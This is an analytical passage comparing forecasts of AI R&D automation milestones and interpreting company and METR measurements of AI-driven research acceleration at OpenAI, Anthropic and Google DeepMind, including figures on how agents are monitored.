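Greenblatt's odds differed much less between two closely related milestones. In spring 2026 he gave a 30% chance of AI R&D parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps 26% for full automation, according to Redwood Research. Here he defined full automation as the point where firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%, which is stricter than Cotra's limit of 25%. His odds of parity rise by 20 percentage points between the end of 2028 and early 2031, or a little under one point a month. At that rate, the four-point gap between the milestones corresponds to roughly five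 months. If that is right, he expects full automation to come soon after AIs matter more than a company's researchers.

### Cotra's "double or triple"

Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast," meaning the number of years until the milestone. Her own forecasts vary that much if the definitions are far enough apart. She expected AI research adequacy, where AIs alone could make at least some progress, within a couple of years, and parity about two years after that. Supremacy, where removing the humans would raise output, would follow within another year. The physical side of AI production would take longer.

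| Forecaster | Easier milestone | Wait | Harder milestone | Wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI research adequacy | About 2 years | AI production parity | About 6.5 years | 3.2 |
| Cotra | AI research parity | About 4 years | AI production parity | About 6.5 years | 1.6 |
| Greenblatt | AI R&D parity | 4.8 years | TED-AI | 8.3 years | 1.7 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | 4.2 years | TED-AI | 7.2 years | 1.7 |
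| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 2.2 years | TED-AI | 3.2 years | 1.5 |

(Waits are counted from early 2026 for Cotra and from April 2026 for the others.)

For the milestones that forecasters quote most often, the wait under the harder definition is about one and a half to two times as long as under the easier one. It triples only when the two milestones are as far apart as AIs that barely keep research going and AIs that matter more than people to the whole chain of production, from mines to data centers.

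Kokotajlo's ratio is the lowest because he expects much faster progress after the automated coder. This outweighs the effect of his dates being the earliest, which would otherwise raise the ratio because a year is a larger part of a short wait. Greenblatt thinks short timelines and expectations of fast later progress generally go together, and that the gap between parity and TED-AI would be smaller if parity came in mid-2028 than if it came in 2031. Confusing two milestones therefore matters less for people with short timelines than Cotra's remark suggests, at least for milestones near the end of the process.

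Two milestones can also have nearly the same median even if they are unlikely to arrive close together. Greenblatt's median for TED-AI is close to late 2034, his median for a form of parity that covers manufacturing, mining and war as well as AI research. But he expects their order to depend on how fast progress is. If progress is fast, AIs will surpass top experts before anyone has built enough robots for the physical work. If it is slow, there will be time to build the robots first, and AIs of roughly human ability could run factories and armies before any AI qualified as TED-AI. His odds for TED-AI are therefore higher than his odds for this form of parity in the early years and lower in the later ones.

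### Kokotajlo and Lifland on the automated coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the automated coder in the same way and forecast it with the same model, yet in April 2026 their medians were two years apart. A few months before, the gap had been slightly more than two years. In between, new AI models did better than either man expected, and both responded by moving their dates about a year and a half earlier, so the gap barely changed.

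Some of the disagreement is about what the milestone requires. In April, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder needed a time horizon of one year, while Lifland thought it needed 125 years, which is seven doublings longer. At Lifland's pace of 4.5 months per doubling, those seven doublings would take more than two and a half years, which is longer than the gap between their dates. The delay would be shorter if later doublings come faster.

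Lifland and Kokotajlo also differ in how far they trust their own model. In January, Lifland set his date for the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did with his parameters, to allow for mistakes and omissions. Without that adjustment, his date would have been only about a year later than Kokotajlo's. He had made a similar correction in April 2025, when he gave 2030 for the superhuman coder and the model gave December 2028. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date, AI Futures Project reports. He again chose a later date than the model's, but adjusted by less because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Kokotajlo knew of no reason strong enough to move far from the model, and set his date one month earlier than the model's.

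This part of the disagreement is about how to adjust a forecast for unknown errors, and has little to do with AI. Someone who has watched a model fail for unforeseen reasons may reasonably expect the next one to fail too, and in 2025 most of the errors in the group's model did make its dates too early. But unknown errors can make dates either too early or too late, so always moving them later requires a reason beyond the model being imperfect. One reason Lifland had was that good training data might be harder to obtain than the model assumes.

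Kokotajlo and Lifland were about four years apart on TED-AI, twice their gap on the automated coder. Their different estimates of a parameter for research taste help to explain why. The parameter sets how quickly AIs' taste improves, relative to the spread among human researchers, as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo's median was 3 and Lifland's was 2.1, so AI taste improves about 43% more on Kokotajlo's estimate for the same growth in effective compute. This makes little difference before the automated coder arrives, but it has a large effect on how long it takes to get from there to TED-AI, because taste is what AIs still lack at that point. Lifland raised his figure to 2.3 in August because of a forthcoming test of research taste, and this change should bring their forecasts slightly closer.

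Lifland, a co-author of the model, also expected less time between the automated coder and TED-AI than the model forecast, about three years rather than about six. He put the automated coder later than the model did and TED-AI a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and on the wider economy.

Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast with the group in August, handled the same omission with a rough rule. For each simulation, he drew a maximum wait between the automated coder and TED-AI, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. In a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months, in case research contains unavoidable delays that the model ignores. Even in a forecast based on a detailed model, the gap between milestones still depends a good deal on judgment.

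### Dividing a gap between definitions and people

Suppose that someone hears of an automated coder in mid-2028 from Kokotajlo and of TED-AI in mid-2033 from Lifland, and wants to know how much of the five-year gap comes from the milestones. There are two ways to work it out:

- Start with Kokotajlo's forecast and change the milestone. His date moves from mid-2028 to mid-2029. Lifland's date for the same milestone is four years later. The definition accounts for one year and the people for four.
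- Start with Kokotajlo's forecast and change the person. The date for an automated coder moves from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Lifland's date for TED-AI is three years after that. The definition accounts for three years and the people for two.

Both calculations are correct, so the definition explains either a fifth or three-fifths of the gap. The two figures would match only if both men expected the same wait between the two milestones, and its length is one of their main disagreements. Any claim that a certain percentage of the disagreement over AI dates is "just definitions" therefore depends on whose estimate of the wait it uses.

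Comparisons between people also show that the disagreement grows as the milestone gets harder:

| Milestone | Medians in spring 2026 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030, Greenblatt a little before Lifland | 2 years |
| AI research parity | Cotra early 2030, Greenblatt early 2031 | 1 year |
| TED-AI | Kokotajlo mid-2029, Lifland mid-2033, Greenblatt second half of 2034 | About 5 years |

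Kokotajlo has not dated parity, which is probably why its range is so narrow. Differences in how TED-AI is defined may explain part of its range. Greenblatt worries that the group's definition, which requires the ability to do 95% of remote jobs, is weaker than intended. His version also requires that a company would prefer the AI to the top human expert in any reasonably important field of research that can be done remotely. This stricter definition could explain some of the gap between his later forecast and Lifland's, even though both use the same label.

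### How steady the answers are

A gap of a few months between two of a person's dates may mean nothing, because the dates themselves can shift by that much. Greenblatt wrote in his spring essay that thinking more about the question had moved his dates moderately later within a week. In a comment on Kokotajlo and Lifland's April update, he gave early 2031 as his median for full automation of AI R&D, but in the essay that was his median for parity, which he considers easier. He also gave a 25% chance of full automation by about mid-2028 in the comment, and 26% by the end of that year in the essay. Taken together, these figures would leave only a 1% chance of it happening in the second half of 2028.

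He also placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland in that comment, then corrected this after rechecking his numbers. His dates were close to Lifland's on both milestones, somewhat earlier for the automated coder and somewhat later for TED-AI. A professional AI forecaster can thus misremember which colleague he agrees with. Differences of a year or more between milestones probably reflect real beliefs, but differences of a few months are too small to distinguish from noise.

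New evidence can change a forecast date more than a different definition does. In late 2025, Greenblatt's median for full automation of AI R&D was about January 2034. He said that if AIs were speeding up research engineers threefold by June 2026 and usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would expect full automation around mid-2029 and powerful AI around the start of 2031. That evidence would move his date for full automation about four and a half years earlier, whereas the two milestones would be only a year and a half apart.

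Two people who agree on the milestone and the technology could still give different dates because they make different assumptions about politics. Until August 2026, Kokotajlo's group had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its documents implied that they did, but some members had assumed the opposite. The group now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Greenblatt's spring forecasts mostly leave out aggressive attempts to slow AI but include ordinary regulatory obstacles, though he was unsure of that.

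### One label for several milestones

Records of a single person's forecasts over many years can hide changes of milestone. AI Futures Project has listed Kokotajlo's medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2018, with AGI now taken to mean TED-AI. The older entries come from whatever he was asked or wrote at the time:

| Date | Recorded median | What the forecast was about |
|---|---|---|
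| 2018 | 2070 | Parity between human and machine intelligence, extrapolated from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The same kind of milestone, extrapolated from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote |
| April 2025 | 2028 | An intelligence explosion |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI |

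The recorded median twice moved 20 years earlier, the second time within 2020. Kokotajlo may well have changed his mind a great deal that year, but the entries also switch from a median that someone had to extrapolate to his direct statement about a different event, a point of no return, which could come before any AI matched people at everything. The later entries are more comparable, since AI that could do 99% of remote jobs would be close to TED-AI.

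Even people who work together can lose track of which milestone a date refers to. When AXRP asked Lifland in August 2026 why his group had once expected superhuman AI in 2027, he first asked which kind the interviewer meant, since the answer depended on it. He then said that when they began writing the scenario, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, or maybe for superintelligence, though the superintelligence median might have been 2030. Since Lifland was unsure despite having co-written the scenario, readers who saw only the year in its title were unlikely to know which milestone it referred to.

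### What surveys and interviews add

Four forecasters are a small group, and all of them think about these milestones for a living. Surveys reach many more people, but the answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two milestones that sound almost the same. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116.

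An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, or only slightly later if the questions differ on cost or special cases. Instead it is 69 years later, about twenty times the largest gap in the table of individual forecasts. The respondents may have pictured separate technical problems when they read "task" and whole working lives when they read "occupation." Whatever the reason, the difference measures the effect of wording and is weak evidence of how much time would separate two real events.

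The problem becomes worse when someone uses such a survey to date the automation of AI research. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, cites the same survey as finding that more than half of researchers gave at least even odds that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044. He explains in a footnote that the date comes from the question about machines that can do everything, which by definition includes AI research. The date apparently differs from 2047 because he used a different summary of the same answers. He adds that other phrasings gave different results, which suggests that the forecasts are not robust.

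The respondents agreed more about the ranking, and placed AI research among the harder occupations to automate fully. Because the dates for occupations are so late, that ranking could put the automation of AI research as a job well after 2044, although the same survey supports a date in the 2040s for AI research as a set of tasks. Individual answers ranged from years to centuries. Such a survey can show how much a change of wording matters and, if the wording stays the same from one survey to the next, whether opinion is moving, but it is a poor guide to the decade in which a laboratory could do without its researchers.

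Interviews allow the interviewer to fix the meaning of a question. For Epoch AI, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers in 2024 about their own work and what AI might do to it over the next five years. Their forecasts were far apart:

- Two expected AI agents that could write code and carry out experiments from a researcher's description in ordinary language. From what they said about their working time, this might automate half or more of their jobs.
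- Four expected better assistants that would be useful but would rarely take over whole tasks.
- Two expected only a modest effect. One of these pessimists called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

Owen also described two tests to them and asked what it would mean if AI could pass. In one, an AI had to implement sparse attention, a technique that reduces the computation a language model needs. In the other, it had to find a bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Five of the eight said AI that could do work like the first would significantly accelerate AI R&D, and six said the same of the second. The skeptics thought the tasks were too simple, or doubted AI would be reliable enough to be useful.

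Once the ability was specified, most of the eight agreed about its consequences. They still disagreed about when AI would have it and how much partial automation would help in the meantime. This is some evidence that a common definition removes one source of disagreement but does not resolve the disagreement over dates. However, eight people are too few for a difference between five and six to mean anything. The question also gave no number for a "significant" acceleration, so a researcher who meant 20% and one who meant a doubling could both say yes.

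The interviews also suggest that people choose definitions that fit their forecasts. The two interviewees who expected the most automation wanted tests of what agents can do alone, while the two who expected the least were the keenest to measure how much AI tools help human researchers. Someone who expects human researchers to remain essential will naturally define progress as help for them. If this pattern is common, a person's preferred milestone is a clue to the date they will forecast.

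### Forecasters who listen to one another

The four forecasters' opinions are not independent. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him. He gave a median of late 2029 that August after a conversation with Greenblatt, with whom he broadly agreed. In 2024, Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Greenblatt's analysis of Anthropic's prediction before he published it.

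Listening to well-informed colleagues usually improves a forecast, but it also makes agreement among forecasters less informative. One persuasive argument can move several people's dates at once, and if it is wrong, all those dates will be wrong. Shared arguments may also affect the gaps between milestones, because Greenblatt has used AI 2027's account of how coding automation leads to more general AI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write AI 2027.

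The remaining differences between Kokotajlo and Lifland are more informative because the two have worked together for years, know each other's arguments and share a model. A misunderstanding about the automated coder is therefore unlikely to explain why their forecasts were still two years apart.

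## What company measurements and outside tests show

People can disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone even after a company announces that it has. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had finished its automated research intern, citing data on how its own researchers use AI agents. Anthropic published different kinds of figures that month, while METR was partway through an eleven-week examination of the company's internal data. Whether these measurements show that AI has reached a milestone depends on the milestone and its exact wording.

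### The evidence for OpenAI's intern

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Counting a workday as eight hours, that is about 25 hours of agent running time per person per working day. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than total human working time. OpenAI also reported that the median researcher's daily AI use, valued at the prices it charges outside customers, rose from more than $600 in August to $2,400 by October.

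These figures show how much people use agents, but an agent that works for six hours and fails adds as many hours as one that succeeds. Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report gives success rates for agents working on their own:

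| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's definition of the intern includes tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, which are longer than any in the table. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about a quarter. If the next two doublings had the same effect, agents in October would have completed, without help, about 20% of tasks that take two to four working days. The same calculation gives about 4% for March.

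An agent that succeeds one time in five can carry out such tasks in some sense, and it would presumably succeed more often if a researcher stepped in. OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible under its September wording, which allows human direction and sets no success rate. It is harder to defend under Pachocki's April wording, since he expected an intern to work mostly autonomously. If an intern must also succeed at least half the time, as in METR's 50% time horizon, OpenAI's agents fell slightly short even on tasks of two to four hours.

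That figure is much lower than the horizon of at least 16 hours that METR gave Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since real research is messier than a test suite. Researchers may also step in before an agent can recover from a mistake, and they probably hand over harder work as agents improve. The success rates therefore measure how well people and agents worked together in 2026, and the agents might have done better or worse without supervision.

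In October 2025 Pachocki had also said that interns would meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers. The company has some evidence of this. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these activities.

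High-level planning made up a very small share of the text that agents produced. This suggests that OpenAI is still far from an automated AI researcher that chooses its own projects, but it isn't evidence against the intern, which works on other people's ideas. The share probably understates the agents' role somewhat, because a one-page plan can set out weeks of coding.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in March. The companies and their tools differ, and people may also answer more cautiously when asked about losing colleagues.

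This survey question resembles the test for an automated coder, in which a company must choose between its AIs and its software engineers. But the test requires the company to give up all its engineers, whereas a team that gives up 40% of its people can still keep its best engineers. So even if engineers make up 40% of the staff, the survey does not show that OpenAI would give up all of them to keep its AIs.

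### A 43% chance of something already announced

FutureSearch, a forecasting service, estimated a 43% chance that OpenAI's announcement met the criteria of a question about the research intern. It lowered its estimate slightly because the question required the system to be "autonomous."

OpenAI had already made the announcement and published its data, so the 43% mainly reflected uncertainty about whether a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction counts as autonomous. A reader who took it as a forecast of AI progress would misunderstand it. Someone who had correctly predicted what OpenAI's agents could do by September might still lose a bet on the question.

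One way to avoid the problem is to settle such a question by whether OpenAI says it has an intern. That is easy to check, but it lets OpenAI choose the standard. A numerical threshold would be better, such as success without help on half of all research tasks that take a skilled person two to four days. By the rough estimate of 20%, OpenAI's agents would clearly fail that test in October. However, only OpenAI has the data, and its classifier would have to judge the outcomes.

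### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a figure for how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI. Anthropic calls it the R&D Automation Index and bases it on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL), from AL0 to AL5. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports the results:

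| Level | AI's part in the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | None, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks under close human direction | Roughly 64% to 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| AL5 | Works with no human involved | None |

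(The shares for AL3 and for the levels below it follow from Anthropic's statement that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.)

At AL4, an AI "leads" the work, but a human still makes the request and supervises. The word could mislead, because the person who leads a research project usually decides what it is about. An AI at AL4 could still be no more than an intern, and even if the share at AL4 rose to 100%, humans could still be choosing every project. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5, a much more demanding level, as an AI that identifies a problem, decides what work it requires, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without people.

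*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 prediction extends the index's trend in AL4, but the year-end prediction requires AL5, which has no trend to extend because every measurement so far is zero.

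The index has also risen surprisingly fast. On the logit scale that Thomas Kwa uses in his forecasting model, going from 1% to 26% in six months is a rise of 3.5, or about 7 a year. Kwa's ranges imply a rise of only 0.6 to 1.7 a year at the growth rates of early 2026. But Kwa measures the share of work that AIs could do, while Anthropic measures the share that Claude actually did at a certain level. If much of the work was already just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude, or in how staff used it, could have raised a large part of it to AL4.

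Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages and other documents. A model could favor work by a similar AI. The records could also distort the ratings, because agents document nearly everything they do, while a researcher may settle a project's direction in a conversation that nobody writes down. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Using the same rater and rules every month would make the trend more reliable than the absolute figures, though the ratings could still become more generous as the models change.

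Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder requires 30 agents for each research engineer, so 30,000 agents would already be enough for a company with 1,000 research engineers. Present systems lack the required skill and possibly the required speed.

### Has AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

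In August, the month for which Anthropic reported the 26% figure, the company stated in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

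Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace of progress. If AI saved no human time on 10% of the work, halved the time people spend on the 64% at AL3, and cut it by 90% on the 26% at AL4, people would need about 45% of the time they needed before. That would in effect increase the supply of labor 2.2-fold. With a fixed number of chips, Kwa's equation implies that this would raise research output by only 8% to 33%. These time savings are guesses, but the index would have to be much higher to imply a doubling by itself.

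METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) approached the question from the other end, by measuring how quickly the company's models were improving. Its main yardstick was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The answer depends on the models and methods used:

| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier pace |
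|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4x |
| METR, range across ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x not surprising |

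Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the 1.4x figure and the range across methods. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the Haiku figure and reports two more reasons for caution. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they could exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

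METR's result is also compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled its progress. If the pace had risen from 1 to 2 by October and AI supplied 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. Other causes contributed more in late 2025, so AI's average contribution over the year was smaller still. Anthropic may therefore have reached a milestone that requires progress to double for any reason, but it may not have reached one that requires AI to have caused and sustained the doubling.

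METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its interviews suggested that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. The finding is therefore evidence that AI gives researchers a large uplift, but only weak evidence about how Anthropic would fare with its AIs and no human researchers.

### How much uplift a doubling takes

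Anthropic and its critics also disagree about how much more productive staff would have to be for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that this would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe." With an observed uplift of 4x, that means about 40x. The essay is very skeptical of that figure and guesses that progress would double if employees worked about five times as fast.

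The disagreement comes down to α, the exponent on labor in Kwa's equation. If 40x is needed to double research output with a fixed supply of chips, α is about 0.19, in the middle of Kwa's range. If 5x is enough, α is 0.43, somewhat above it. The two values imply quite different effects from the gains that Anthropic's staff have reported:

| Reported uplift | Research output if 40x is needed for a doubling | Research output if 5x is needed |
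|---|---|---|
| 4x (March 2026) | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 12x (October 2026) | 1.6x | 2.9x |

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the October figure comes from informal Slack polls about Anthropic's most capable internal model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. Even if the 12x were accurate, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x would include both results in the table, so its assessment does not settle who is right.

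In OpenAI's survey, researchers in effect treated losing 40% of a team's people as about as bad as losing 30% of its chips. In Kwa's equation, this means that 0.6^α = 0.7^ζ, where ζ is the exponent on computing power, so α is about 0.7 times ζ. If the two exponents add up to one, α is 0.41, and a labor speed-up of 5.4x would double output. This is close to the guess in Redwood Research's essay. But the survey provides only a hint, because the answers are medians from two separate questions, and what matters to one team may differ from what matters to a whole company.

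### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Some companies have written AI R&D milestones into their safety policies, and reaching one can oblige them to take further precautions. This gives them reason to define the milestones carefully, but also to be slow to declare that they have reached them.

Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI R&D. In its August risk report, the company judged that the models it had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been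 crossed already.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though the exact amount was hard to state. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

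When estimates are this close to two, small choices about measurement decide whether the threshold is met. Anthropic could include its unreleased models or leave them out, count all of the acceleration or only AI's share, and compare it with a slow period or a fast one. Most of these choices change the estimate by more than the difference between 1.97 and 2. If some precautions started at 1.5x and others at 3x, less would depend on a single disputed estimate.

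Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate "critical capability levels" for automating AI R&D and for accelerating it. These levels mark the threats that call for its strictest safeguards. Separating them is useful because either automation or acceleration could come first. People with very good tools could double the pace of research while still doing an essential part of every project, and a company short of chips could automate most of its research and gain little speed.

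FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, lists both levels as not reached. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest version of the card to October 13, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D and says that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

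The first finding differs sharply from METR's estimate for Anthropic. Google may get less out of its models. It may also be using a stricter standard, since "end-to-end" could exclude speed-ups from helping people with parts of their work, which made up most of what METR found at Anthropic. To compare the two, both companies would have to apply the same measure to the same period.

FutureSearch gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds before the end of 2027. That forecast depends on more than whether the company's AI is capable enough, because the company also has to notice, decide that the evidence meets its definition, and publish the result.

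### Research with no one steering

The company figures mostly describe people and AIs working together. Full automation and AI research parity both depend on what AIs can do without people, so measuring them requires a different kind of test.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not have learned the answers from published work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results.

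On this evidence, agents can build and run a small project and still fail to produce acceptable research. The test was a success if an automated researcher is defined by its ability to carry out experiments, but a failure if it must produce a result that experts accept. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the original authors may have judged the agents' approach against their own. Reviewers who didn't know whether people or AIs wrote a paper would make a fairer comparison.

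Agents look better on tests of research taste. In one test, Anthropic had a model propose the next step in a real research session and compared its proposal with the step the human had chosen. Claude Opus 4.5's proposal was better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time in April 2026, according to gentic.news. P-Zero Research also found, in preliminary results, that Claude Opus 5 matched experts on questions of taste with checkable answers.

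A model could do well on such tests and still fail at a whole project. In Anthropic's test, a person had already chosen the problem and brought the research to the point where the next step mattered. A complete project requires a long series of choices. If each of 20 important choices has a 95% chance of being good enough, the chance that all 20 are is 36%. Agents can correct some bad choices, but only if they notice them. A test of taste on single decisions is therefore relevant to the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, but it doesn't show that an AI meets it.

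### Present systems and the milestones

The evidence to November 2026 supports fairly clear answers for the strongest milestones, and less clear ones for the weakest:

| Milestone | Reached? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern, September 2026 wording | Probably | Agents complete some day-long research tasks, with people directing them |
| Automated research intern that works mostly autonomously | Doubtful | Without help, agents succeed at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours |
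| AI research adequacy | Unknown | No company is known to have left research to agents for long enough to find out |
| Automated coder | Probably not | Agents succeed alone at only 25% of tasks in writing code for OpenAI's systems that serve its models |
| AI research parity | Probably not | People still set priorities and choose which results to pursue |
| Full automation of AI R&D | No | Anthropic rates none of its measured AI R&D as fully autonomous |

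The entry for the automated coder is less certain than it looks. Agents working alone only have to match engineers who have no AI, and they can make up for a low success rate by trying many times, if there is a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Four independent attempts at a task with a 25% chance of success would produce at least one success 68% of the time. But an agent that fails because it doesn't understand a company's code will probably fail the same way on the next attempt.

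The evidence on parity is mostly indirect. According to McCandlish's summary, METR believed that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This suggests that Anthropic would lose more without its researchers than without its AIs, but neither McCandlish nor METR reported a direct comparison.

### Measurements that would separate the milestones

Chan and colleagues propose metrics that a company could use to track automation from several sides, because no single metric follows it perfectly. Some of them correspond closely to the points on which definitions of an automated researcher differ:

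| Proposed metric | What it could help to decide |
|---|---|
| Randomized trials that compare humans and AI | How close AI is to parity, if one group consists of AIs alone |
| How researchers spend their time | Which phases of the work people still do |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI chooses directions or only carries them out |
| Lists of what AIs have permission to do | How much supervision the company still requires |
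| Number of researchers on the staff | Whether AI is replacing people in practice |
| Share of R&D spending that goes to capital rather than labor | How far the company has shifted from people to AI |
| Distribution of computing power across uses | Whether chips limit the gain from automation |

Trials would be the most direct test of parity, but also among the most expensive. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the distribution of computing power and the capital share relatively easy for a company to track. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for commercially sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Such reporting might have helped with METR's assessment, which was heavily redacted.

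Spending figures are easy to collect but can be misleading. At $2,400 a day, OpenAI's median researcher would use about $600,000 worth of AI in a year of 250 working days, and each of the heaviest tenth of users would use at least $5.75 million. If the company valued AI and its researchers by what it spent on each, many of its teams would already be near or past parity, but the success rates suggest they are not. The sums are also based on list prices, which are probably well above what it costs OpenAI to run its own models.

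Both OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish figures on oversight, which Chan and colleagues also want companies to track. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at around 50 of them. At least for security, an AI that works "under human supervision" may therefore be supervised mostly by other AIs. Definitions that give people a supervisory role rarely specify how much of the work they must look at.

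Companies also need a common measure of progress if "twice as fast" is to mean the same thing at each of them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen before, with lower scores being better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Because the measure has stayed the same while benchmarks have been replaced, it could show whether progress had accelerated.

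Companies would have to use the same texts, however, and make sure that no model had trained on them. Perplexity also mainly reflects the first stage of training, so it could miss improvements from the later stages that teach a model to work as an agent. And a faster fall in perplexity could come from more chips or better research, so companies would have to report how much computing power they used before anyone could credit the change to automated researchers.

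## How much disagreement remains on a common definition

Comparing dates fairly requires converting every forecast to a single milestone. Full automation of AI R&D is the best choice because it lies among the milestones that company leaders have dated, and several outside forecasters have dated it directly. Ajeya Cotra defines it most exactly, as the point at which the leading AI company could lose all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%.

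### The dates as people gave them

Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, forecast something close to this in *Import AI 455*. He gave a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement, and 30% for 2027. If no model can do it by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that the current technology has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

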